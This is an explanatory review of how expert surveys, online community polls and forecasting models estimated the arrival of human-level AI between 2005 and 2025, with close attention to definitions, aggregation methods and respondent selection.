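# How Expert Opinion on the Arrival of Human-Level AI Changed Between 2005 and 2025

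## What does an AI timeline state, and whose opinion counts as expert?

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability, usually one close to that of people. AI research began in the 1950s with the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and promises of general human-level AI within a few decades soon followed (Müller and Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when computers would show intelligence "at adult human level". The median answer was fifty years, or 2022, according to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015).

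Polls on when human-level AI will arrive became frequent only after 2005. Since then, pollsters have surveyed conference audiences, published researchers, blog readers and people with a good record of predicting political events. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, concludes that all five groups of forecasters it covers shortened their estimates in recent years. Whether that means experts changed their minds depends on what each group was predicting and who was in it.

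### The event behind the date

A usable timeline has an event, a probability and a year. People tend to remember only the year, which means little without the event.

The most common name for the event is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Authors differ on how full that range must be and which human to compare the AI with. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task" that humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes that definition, partly because it leaves out physical skills such as locomotion. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the standard and propose scoring AI against it from 0 to 100%, using the test batteries psychologists give to people.

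Müller and Bostrom avoided the term AGI in the questionnaire they sent out in 2012 and 2013, because it would have tied their survey to a particular camp. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine able to do the work of most professions at least as well as "a typical human". AI Impacts kept the name for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), first run in 2016, but used a stricter definition, under which HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether employers would use them. In their paper on the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) point out that the older and easier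 definition should produce earlier dates, other things being equal.

Some ESPAI respondents get a question about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead, meaning the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 survey put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2047 and on FAOL by 2116. The 69-year gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace, Stewart and colleagues do not know the reason for it, though the wording of the questions is one possibility.

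Forecasts depend on the threshold a question sets, even when the wording hardly changes. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed attendees at three AI conferences in 2018 about when AI would be able to automate given shares of the tasks that people do for pay. The median forecast gave even odds of AI being able to automate 90% of these tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years.

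Two forecasts can therefore give the same year and still disagree. The 2023 ESPAI gave 2047 for HLMI, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that superforecasters gave the same year for AGI in the spring of 2026. (Superforecasters are people whom organizers have selected for their accurate records on short-term, mostly geopolitical, questions.) The Institute's AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. HLMI, read literally, must also do physical work such as bricklaying, and must do all of its work more cheaply than people.

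The superforecasters' median year for AGI, 2047, is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median superforecaster thought 80% likely. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2047 at half of 80%, or 40%.

Forecasts of 2030 also refer to different events. In early December 2026, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on a website where some 1,900 people have entered forecasts, stood at April 2030. The system must meet four conditions, and 80,000 Hours notes that they include general robotic abilities. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that participants in its earlier online survey also had a median of 2030, but for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which doesn't require a robot. The group calls this event HLMI too, with the H standing for "human-level".

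### From three answers to a curve

The median year is the year by which a forecaster gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving. It doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, so many surveys also ask for the years by which the chance reaches 10% and 90%.

Suppose that a researcher, Anna, gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2060. These are three points on a cumulative probability curve, which never falls because it shows the chance that the event has happened by each year. Subtracting each point from the next gives a 40% chance that human-level AI arrives between 2030 and 2040, and another 40% between 2040 and 2060. The remaining 10% is the chance that it arrives after 2060 or never. It would be wrong to say that Anna predicts 2040, because she thinks it as likely as not that human-level AI won't have arrived by then.

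To infer a person's forecast for other years, an analyst has to fit a curve to their answers. AI Impacts uses a gamma distribution, a standard statistical curve with two adjustable numbers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that such a curve can match two points exactly but generally not three, and that respondents never see the curve fitted to their answers. In Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data, using a more flexible curve changed the group result only slightly, but the method of combining individual forecasts could change it substantially.

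Suppose a second researcher, Ben, answers 2060, 2100 and 2200. AI Impacts combines respondents by averaging their probabilities for each year. Anna gives a 90% chance that the event will have happened by 2060 and Ben gives 10%, so the average is 50% and the pair's median year is 2060, even though Anna is nearly sure that it will have happened by then and Ben is nearly sure that it will not. Averaging their two median years instead would give 2070.

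A group's forecast can also be summarized by putting everyone's 50% years in order and taking the middle one. Müller and Bostrom did this and got 2040, while the mean of the same answers was 2081. The form accepted years from 2012 to 5000, and a few very late answers made the mean about four decades later than the middle answer. Respondents could also choose "never", as 28 of the 170 did for the 90% question, but the averages leave those answers out. A group's "median year" can mean either the middle answer or a point on a combined curve, and the two may differ.

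Adamczewski recommends quoting at least two points on the curve instead of a single year. For the 2023 survey, with the HLMI and FAOL answers pooled, these are a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A few older polls asked for a year without a probability. AI Impacts finds it unclear how participants interpreted the question, but they may have given the year by which they saw a 50% chance.

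### Dates and distances

In the 2016 ESPAI, the combined curve reached 50% for HLMI in 2061, 45 years away. In the 2022 survey, it reached 50% in 2059, 37 years away. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the timeline as "about eight years shorter in the six years since 2016". That is correct for the time remaining, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, and the date itself moved only two years earlier. After later data cleaning, the 2022 figure became 2060, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues note, which reduces the change in date to one year.

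Experts can also keep giving the same number of years while their predicted date moves later. Müller and Bostrom mention that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when one asks. A community that gave this answer every year from 2005 to 2025 would have moved its predicted date from 2030 to 2050.

The date is the better of the two for testing whether anyone has changed their mind, but it needs a small correction. A forecaster who learns nothing new keeps the same curve but has to rule out the years that have passed without the event. If Anna reaches 2030 and the machine still doesn't exist, she drops the 10% probability she had given to the years before then and scales the remaining 90% up to 100%. Her new median is the year when her old curve reached 55%, a little after 2040. Her date therefore moves slightly later even though she has learned nothing else. When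 a group's date stays the same or moves earlier, either its members have learned something or the group has different members.

### Who is an expert?

AI researchers are the obvious candidates, though Grace, Stewart and colleagues caution that the researchers they surveyed may lack skill at forecasting. Researchers who work directly on AGI probably have the most relevant knowledge, but AI Impacts notes in its 2015 catalog that they are also likely to be optimists, since optimists are the ones who join such projects. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because those who answer differ from the group they are meant to represent. AI Impacts adds that people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

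Toby Walsh raised this problem about Müller and Bostrom's survey in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Only 29 of the survey's 170 respondents came from a list of the most cited AI authors, while 72 had attended an AGI conference. Superforecasters are open to the opposite complaint, because they know how to handle probabilities but know less about AI. 80,000 Hours also warns that their skill at forecasting near-term events may not carry over to a radically new technology decades away.

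Claims about "expert consensus" also rest on different kinds of record. The most systematic is the formal survey, which starts from a list of people, such as everyone who published at certain conferences. Because the organizers know whom they invited, they can compare those who answered with those who did not. A good survey can show how opinion varied within a known population at one moment, but only 15% of the researchers contacted for the 2023 ESPAI took part. Its lead author, Katja Grace, advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

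Polls of forum members and blog readers have no such list. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) describes one from 2007, with 888 participants, as "a guy with a blog polls his readers". Polls like this are good evidence of what an interested community believed, but poor evidence about anyone else.

Public statements by practitioners show what a named person was willing to say on a given day, often without a probability. The heads of AI companies are worth listening to because they have seen systems that outsiders have not, but their need to raise money may influence what they say.

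Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus keep one question open for years and let people revise their answers, so they are the best record of when opinion shifted. However, the forecasters are self-selected, and the group may change from year to year.

Calculated models derive the date from a chain of assumptions. Many of them measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, such as one multiplication. The modeler estimates how many FLOP it would take to train the AI and how fast the available computation is growing, then calculates the year when enough will be available. Since better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, some modelers use "effective compute", the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms.

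The AI Futures Project has a model of this kind. It uses measurements by METR, a research organization, of how long a coding task AI can handle to estimate the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. An Automated Coder is well short of HLMI. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moves his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The model shows what follows from its assumptions, but the choice of assumptions is still a matter of opinion.

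### Consensus as a reconstruction

None of these records contains a number for the "informal consensus" of the field. A writer who says that experts around 2010 expected human-level AI by mid-century has chosen which groups to count and treated several events as one. AI Impacts did this openly in 2015. It merged what it called "a few slightly different meanings" of human-level AI to report that, in seven surveys, the median year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of it fell between 2035 and 2050. One of those surveys asked about passing the Turing test, and another about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

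AI researchers do not seem to think they share a view on timelines. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive; 46% said "a moderate amount" and another 10% said "a lot". Expert forecasts do differ widely. In Adamczewski's pooled reanalysis, a quarter of the experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

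## What did surveys find between 2005 and 2013?

AI Impacts lists nine surveys on human-level AI from 2005 to 2013, if the four groups that Müller and Bostrom polled count as one survey. Only a 2007 online poll by the futurist Bruce Klein had more than 170 respondents, and three surveys had fewer than 30. The organizers recruited their experts in very different places, which seems to have affected the results more than the year of the survey.

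### Two early polls with late dates

The earliest of the nine surveys had little to do with AI research. In 2005 William Sims Bainbridge, of the US National Science Foundation, surveyed 26 contributors to a series of reports on "converging technologies", meaning nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. They estimated when each of 76 predicted applications might be achieved. One prediction was that the "computing power and scientific knowledge will exist to build machines" functionally equivalent to the human brain. The median answer was 2085, the latest date on the list Bainbridge published in the *NBIC3 report*.

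The same people expected a complete map of the brain's connections by 2050, and an account of human beliefs and feelings as "well-defined computational processes" by 2070. They seem to have seen brain-like machines as the last step in a long program of brain science. According to AI Impacts, few of them worked in AI.

AI researchers were better represented at AI@50, a conference that Dartmouth College held in July 2006 to mark fifty years since the workshop that launched the field. The audience included every living participant of the original workshop, along with graduate students on US defense research funding. Attendees answered multiple-choice questions. The organizers never published the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them. One question was about the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123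 people who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". Only 23 expected it within fifty years, including six who expected it within ten.

Of the 123 respondents, 100 (81%) answered either "more than 50 years" or "never". Writers usually give this share as 82% because they add two rounded figures. Even without the people who said "never", the median answer is still more than fifty years, or after 2056.

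This is the most skeptical result of the period, and there are reasons to be careful with it. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* passes on two doubts from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser: many of the voters were probably students, and some may have taken "every aspect" of intelligence to include consciousness. The votes on two neighboring questions give the second doubt some support. Only 21% thought that people would never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought on a machine, and only 14% thought so about the brain's architecture. A good number of voters apparently believed that machines might simulate thought but would always lack some other part of intelligence. (Fewer people voted on these questions, so the comparison is rough.)

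The attendees of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop disagreed among themselves too. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", told the conference that human-level AI was likely by 2056 but not assured. Oliver Selfridge didn't expect it by then.

### The AGI conferences

In the 2000s, only a small minority of AI researchers were trying to build general intelligence directly. They had their own conference series, called AGI, and most surveys from the period polled its attendees or people with similar interests.

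*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 participants at the AGI-09 conference, held in Washington in March 2009. Six were PhD students, and all but four were actively doing AI research. They answered on paper and under their own names. The survey covered four milestones: passing the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass as human), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science and going beyond the human level. For the Turing test, the median years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 2020, 2040 and 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Later lists give this result as the survey's date for human-level AI. The 50% year was 2030 for the third-grade milestone and 2045 for Nobel-quality science.

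The respondents gave reasons for ordering the milestones differently. One thought that Nobel-quality science might come before the Turing test, because passing as human also requires a machine to fake irrationality and other human quirks. Another pointed out that better language processing alone might get a machine through a third-grade exam without making it as intelligent as a third-grade child. A third respondent expected that within thirty years computers would do nearly all the work of doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers "for pennies an hour".

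The survey also asked respondents to imagine that AGI research received $100 billion a year (some forms said $1 billion because of a typo), but their predicted dates moved by only a few years. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers, and several feared that so much money would slow the work by turning scholars into administrators. Goertzel and colleagues think this skepticism was sincere, since the respondents would have received the money.

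*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version of the study, reports that the experts "strongly disagree" on the timing and order of milestones, though most expected human-level AI within decades.

In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford University, polled the audience at its conference on machine intelligence. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) defined human-level machine intelligence as one that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including tasks that need common sense, social skills or scientific creativity. They collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. Assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress, respondents gave median years of 2028, 2050 and 2150 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine. The middle half of the answers for the 50%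 year ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two people thought human-level machine intelligence would never happen.

The group included eight people from AI and robotics, eight from computer science and engineering, six from philosophy and the rest from elsewhere. In his blog post *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), Sandberg calls the survey a small study of a self-selected group and adds that people who answer such surveys "seem to have a fairly similar mental model".

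The writer James Barrat and Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote the AGI-09 study, polled the AGI community again in 2011, by email after that year's conference. Mills (2018) reports in *AGI-11 survey* that 60 people replied and that the conference had more than 200 registrations. Respondents completed the sentence "I believe that AGI (however I define it) will be effectively implemented" by choosing a period. Nearly half chose "before 2030" and nearly 90% chose a date before 2100, so the median answer was the next option, 2030 to 2049. Respondents used their own definitions of AGI, so they could be dating different events, and many complained in their comments about how few options they had.

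In 2011 and 2012 the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 researchers, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. His questions varied a little, but he usually asked when AI would be "roughly as good as humans" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming that politics and the economy developed well and there was no catastrophe. The median answers were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance. No other survey from the period that used probabilities had an earlier 50% year. Kruel's definition may partly explain the early date, because an AI could be good at those four things and still be unable to do most jobs. AI Impacts thinks such a machine might well arrive before fully human-level AI. About half of the interviewees worked on AGI.

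### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 poll was the most careful of the period and the first to put the same question to several communities. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that science continued "without major negative disruption". The poll used the original definition of HLMI, which required a machine to handle most professions and was easier to meet than the later requirement of every task.

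The invitations went to about 550 people in four groups. The first, PT-AI, consisted of participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most were theorists, often critical of claims that progress would be easy, and 43 of 88 replied (49%). The second group attended two conferences on AGI and its risks in Oxford in December 2012, and 72 of 111 replied (65%). The third was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, whose members are published AI researchers. About 250 people were on its mailing list, and 26 replied (10%). The last group was the 100 most-cited living AI authors, mostly senior technical researchers, of whom 29 replied.

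The median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2048 for the PT-AI group, 2040 for the AGI conferences group, and 2050 for both the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors. The Greek researchers had the earliest median year of any group for a 10% chance (2020) and the latest for a 90% chance (2093).

The medians for all respondents combined were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The combined 50% year is the same as that of the AGI attendees, who supplied 42% of the responses, but the other groups' medians were eight or ten years later. Averaging the four groups' medians, which gives each group equal weight, yields 2047. Müller and Bostrom summarize the result as "2040-50", which covers all four groups and is the fairer way to quote it.

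About two thirds of the responses came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organized or hosted, and who knew who was running the survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part, objecting that talk of imminent superintelligence "shows no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". If many other skeptics also refused, the median dates would be too early.

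To check whether non-respondents expected HLMI later, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. Only three answered, and the other 25 were presumably the least interested in the question. The two respondents from the most-cited group gave earlier dates than their group's median, and the one from PT-AI gave a later date. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but they admit that the sample is too small for confidence.

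### How far apart were the enthusiasts and the most-cited researchers?

Müller and Bostrom surveyed AGI conference attendees, who believed that the time had come to pursue general intelligence, and the most-cited AI authors, who had built their reputations in mainstream AI. The most-cited authors gave later dates than the AGI attendees for a 10% chance of human-level AI (2024 against 2022), a 50% chance (2050 against 2040) and a 90% chance (2070 against 2065).

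This gap is smaller than one might expect, and it is loosely measured. Respondents tended to answer in round decades, so a ten-year difference can be a single step between answers. The mean for the 50% year was nearly the same in both groups, 2073 among AGI attendees and 2072 among the most-cited authors, because some of the AGI attendees gave very late dates.

The AI Impacts catalog, the best-known list of these surveys, gives the most-cited authors' answers as 2022, 2040 and 2075. Those are actually the pooled medians of all four groups, so anyone who relies on the catalog will see no gap in the medians either. Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014), a discussion guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, contains the same error.

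Grace's guide also compares forecasts in public statements about AI since 2000, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, had collected. The forecasts of AGI researchers looked like the more optimistic half of those of AI researchers in general. From this and similar comparisons, Grace estimates that selection for optimism could move a community's median forecast by as much as a few decades, but probably no more. Grace calls these calculations rough.

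The mainstream forecasts may also have been too late for social reasons. Grace cites the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who thought AI researchers remembered the field's failed predictions and were anxious to stay respectable. Such researchers might avoid giving early dates even if they privately believed them.

The two groups disagreed much more about what would follow HLMI and how it might be achieved than about when it would arrive. The median AGI attendee gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of HLMI, while the median most-cited author gave 50%. Among AGI attendees, 46% chose whole brain emulation, the copying of a particular brain into software, as one of the approaches that might contribute most to HLMI, while none of the most-cited authors chose it.

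### Hanson's question about past progress

Robin Hanson, an economist who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, asked researchers how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a fraction of the distance to human-level ability. This was closer to their experience than predicting a date, which requires forecasting the whole field. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson first guessed 5 to 10% for the probability-related parts of AI, and a few other veterans at a 2012 conference roughly agreed.

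Over the next five years Hanson put the question to about fifteen experts, mostly at conferences and private meetings. Wendy Hall estimated less than 1% for computer-assisted training, Melanie Mitchell 5% for analogical reasoning, and Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation. Claire Cardie's estimate of 20% for natural language processing was one of the higher figures. In constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling), Boi Faltings said machines had passed the human level twenty years earlier.

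Such an answer can be converted into a date by assuming that the pace stays the same. If a subfield covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years, so 20/*f* − 20 years remain. An answer of 10% leaves 180 years, and 5% leaves 380. Hanson concluded that there was probably "at least a century to go", and maybe many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* later applied the formula to all the usable answers and got a median of 372 years from 2020.

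Estimates of past progress are very hard to reconcile with the direct surveys. *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015) notes that human-level AI was apparently thirty or forty years away, yet most subfields had covered only 5 or 10% of the distance in twenty years. The sample might have over-represented slow subfields or people who are hard to impress.

The 2016 ESPAI included a question similar to Hanson's. The same formula, applied to 107 answers, gave a median of 36 years from 2020. Answers from the eight respondents with at least twenty years in their subfield implied 142 years, while answers from those with less than ten years implied 24. Hanson had asked only veterans, so AI Impacts thinks that experience explains at least part of the difference between the two surveys. Veterans may have a better sense of how slow the work has been, or most of the progress may have been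 recent, in which case a twenty-year average understates the current pace.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of a constant pace. Suppose that a subfield has covered 5% of the distance in twenty years, but that its pace doubles every decade. It covered about 1.7% in the first decade and 3.3% in the second. It will cover 6.7%, 13.3%, 26.7% and 53.3% in the next four, so it will reach the human level in about 39 years instead of 380. A researcher who expected progress to speed up could therefore have told Hanson "5%" and told Müller and Bostrom "2050" without contradiction.

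AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a table that its editors kept adding to, contains no reports from 2012 or 2013 that progress had sped up. It has four from 2014 to 2016, and three of those experts told Hanson that the change had come only in the last two to five years. The early answers to Hanson's question therefore conflict with the early surveys, unless the people forecasting human-level AI for 2040 or 2050 were assuming an acceleration that veterans of the field had not yet noticed.

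### Was there a consensus?

The table compares the results. Where it lists three years, they are the group's median estimates of when the chance of human-level AI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Survey | Who answered | Answers (response rate) | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converging technologies, 2005 | Contributors to technology reports, few in AI | 26 | Means to build machines functionally equivalent to the brain | Median 2085 |
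| AI@50, 2006 | AI researchers and students | 123 | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 81% more than 50 years or never |
| AGI-09, 2009 | AGI conference attendees | 21 | Passing the Turing test | 2020, 2040, 2075 |
| Oxford conference, January 2011 | Mixed academics interested in machine intelligence | 35 (41%) | Substituting for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028, 2050, 2150 |
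| AGI-11, 2011 | AGI conference attendees | 60 | AGI, "however I define it" | Nearly half before 2030 |
| Kruel's interviews, 2011–12 | Researchers, about half in AGI | 37 | Roughly human ability in science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025, 2035, 2070 |
| PT-AI, 2012 | Philosophers and theorists of AI | 43 (49%) | HLMI (most professions) | 2023, 2048, 2080 |
| AGI conferences, 2012 | AGI conference attendees | 72 (65%) | HLMI (most professions) | 2022, 2040, 2065 |
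| Greek AI association, 2013 | Published AI researchers | 26 (10%) | HLMI (most professions) | 2020, 2050, 2093 |
| Most-cited authors, 2013 | Senior AI researchers | 29 (29%) | HLMI (most professions) | 2024, 2050, 2070 |
| The last four groups pooled | | 170 (31%) | HLMI (most professions) | 2022, 2040, 2075 |
| Hanson's question, 2012–17 | Mostly veterans of AI subfields | About 15 | Share of the distance to human level covered in 20 years | Typically 5–10%, implying 180–380 more years |

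No organizer asked the same people the same question twice, so the apparent shift in the listed dates from late in the century toward 2040 doesn't necessarily mean that experts grew more optimistic between 2005 and 2013. The closest to a repeated survey were the polls at AGI conferences in 2009 and 2012, which both gave 2040 as the 50% year. The first asked about passing a Turing test and the second about HLMI, but Müller and Bostrom think a machine with HLMI could very likely pass a Turing test. These two polls give no evidence that the AGI community changed its mind between 2009 and 2012.

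No one measured a consensus across AI research as a whole. Goertzel and colleagues wrote in 2010 that their own results agreed "in broad terms" with the AI@50 poll, because both suggested that many informed people expected human-level AI around mid-century. That is a generous reading of the AI@50 poll, in which four out of five respondents put human-level AI more than fifty years away or ruled it out. The later evidence on mainstream researchers consists of 55 replies from the Greek association and the list of most-cited authors, and most of the people invited from those two groups did not reply.

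The range of 2035 to 2050 that AI Impacts drew from these surveys mostly reflects the views of people who attended conferences on machine intelligence or were willing to discuss it with an interviewer. The mainstream researchers who did reply in 2013 were at the late end of that range. The groups' medians were similar, but individuals within a group often gave dates decades apart. Around 2012, people who took the question seriously tended to give human-level AI an even chance of arriving by about 2050, but nobody then had the data to show that AI researchers in general agreed.

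## What did online communities expect?

Much of the argument about AI timelines took place online, among people who mostly worked in other fields. Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), started SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology. The discussion continued on Overcoming Bias, a blog written mainly by Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, and then on LessWrong, a forum about rational thinking that grew out of the blog in 2009. Members of the Effective Altruism Forum, who want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, later took up the subject.

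Early on, these communities tended to forecast the "singularity" rather than human-level AI. The term loosely means a point at which machine intelligence speeds up change so much that the past is a poor guide to the future.

### Klein's friends and LessWrong's members

In August 2007 Bruce Klein asked people online, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* reports 888 responses from unspecified "friends", roughly half of whom gave a date before 2050. AI Impacts' catalog of surveys lists the median as 2030–2050, but given that share, it must be near the late end of the range. Müller and Bostrom mention that Klein was then at the Singularity Institute and at Novamente, a company trying to build AGI. Many of the friends were therefore probably already enthusiasts.

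LessWrong first surveyed its members in 2009. Yvain's *Survey Results* (2009) gives a median of mid-2067 for the singularity, from a survey of 166 people. The mean was the year 9899, which Yvain attributes to one person who answered 100,000. One such answer among a hundred or more would raise the mean by less than a thousand years, so there were probably other extreme answers or a misprint. When Yvain asked again in 2011, the median was 2080.

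| Year | People who took the survey | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | Year in which the singularity might take place | Mid-2067 |
| 2011 | 1,090 | Year of the singularity | 2080 (middle half of answers 2050–2150) |
| 2012 | 1,195 | Year of the singularity | Left out of the published results |

The series can't simply be continued past 2012, because the organizers changed the question. The early versions didn't make clear how people should answer if they thought the singularity might never happen. Suppose a member gives it a 60% chance of ever happening, spread evenly over the years from 2020 to 2120. If it happens, it is equally likely to come before or after 2070, but the total probability that it has happened doesn't reach 50% until 2103. Both years are reasonable answers to the early question. A member who took the question to ask when the total probability reaches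 50% could give no year at all if they thought the singularity less than 50% likely. Members complained about this at the time. A later version asked for the year that the singularity is equally likely to fall before or after, assuming it occurs. Some members would give an earlier year to this version than to the old one, even if their beliefs hadn't changed.

LessWrong's own list of its surveys includes none for 2010, 2015, 2018, 2019 or 2021, so there is little data for several of the years when AI was changing quickly.

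The move from 2067 to 2080 is only weak evidence that the community became more cautious. The first survey was small, and the middle half of the answers to the second spanned a century. Some members suspected that an earlier question, which mentioned the year 2100, had pulled answers toward that date. Yvain changed the question order after 104 responses and found no significant difference in the answers. The membership had also grown several times over. The average answer to most of the other unusual questions, such as whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, stayed within a percentage point or two, so the newcomers seem to have had a fairly similar general outlook to the old members.

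These dates are surprisingly late for people who worried so much about AI. Müller and Bostrom's four groups gave medians between 2040 and 2050 for HLMI. Part of the difference may be because these dates are for the singularity, which could follow human-level AI by decades. Some members may also have given a late year to express doubt that the singularity would happen at all.

The median member in 2011 was 25 years old. One reader of the results calculated that such a person could expect to live until about 2061, 19 years before a singularity in 2080. The dates therefore also don't fit the common suspicion that futurists predict the singularity will arrive just within their own lifetimes.

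### Who was answering?

The people answering LessWrong's surveys changed from one survey to the next. *2022 Survey Results* points out that the mean age of respondents was 27 in every survey from 2009 to 2014 and only 28 by 2016. If the same people had kept answering, it would have risen by a year every year. LessWrong was gaining new members about as fast as it lost old ones. Yvain estimated that of the roughly 1,200 people who took the 2012 survey, 500 had taken the previous one, 400 had been around but hadn't taken it, and 300 were new.

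The share of respondents who worked in AI or studied it also rose, from about 4% in 2011 to nearly 16% in 2023, and was about the same in 2024. Since optimists are more likely to go into AI, this could have made the forum's predicted dates earlier even if no individual member changed their mind. Working in the field could also have given these members better information. A survey of the whole membership can't separate these effects unless it follows individuals from year to year.

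Answering was voluntary, and the number of respondents varied widely. There were 3,083 in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 279 in 2024, when the organizer had put less effort into publicity. The post announcing the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) describes the survey as the best view of who uses the site, which is probably true, but it reaches only people who see the announcement and have time to spare. Yvain noticed in 2012 that some people whose lives revolved around the community had never taken it.

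The people who argued in the comments were an even narrower group. In a 2013 discussion, one participant told a member whose median date for AGI was 2100 that no other "halfway-sane person" had ever given a median that late. The participant thought AGI could take until 2120 only if growth in computing power nearly stopped early in the century and academic AI research stagnated. Yet two years earlier, a quarter of the surveyed members had put the singularity at 2150 or later. Someone who read only the discussions would have thought the community expected AI much sooner than it did.

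Some participants in the discussions were also skeptical. Shane Legg of DeepMind thought 2025 was the single most likely year for human-level AI. In a thread about this view, one member put the chance that mainstream academia had overlooked a large probability of superhuman AI within fifteen years at only about 5%.

Members' answers were also not independent, because many members had read the same authors. The average respondent to the 2009 survey had read about half of Overcoming Bias, with a slight preference for Yudkowsky's posts over Hanson's. Yvain found that those who had read more were more likely to believe in cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, both of which the blog had argued for at length. There was no similar link between reading and belief in God or aliens. The posts may have persuaded people,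 or people who already agreed may have read more of them.

If a few writers could shift opinion on quantum mechanics, they could presumably shift it on AI. Yvain lists no significant correlations with the singularity date, but an ordinary correlation was unlikely to find any with answers like 100,000 in the data. Katja Grace raised the same problem for timeline surveys in general in AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* (2015). She thought their agreement was probably mostly evidence that "people talk to each other" and hear the same famous predictions. It was still some evidence of accuracy, since surveys that disagreed wildly could not all be right.

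### What would the AI be made of?

The 2009 survey gives a rough idea of how members thought the singularity would happen. Of the 114 who had an opinion, 85 (75%) preferred Yudkowsky's version and 29 preferred Hanson's. Yudkowsky expected someone to write an AI that could improve its own design, with each improvement making the next easier, until it far exceeded human ability. Hanson expected whole brain emulation to come first, with the copied brains doing most of the work and the whole economy growing much faster, without any single machine taking the lead.

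Today's AI came from training very large neural networks on a great deal of data, an approach that had little place in either version. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, loosely modeled on neurons. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs are good, and nobody has to understand how the finished network works.

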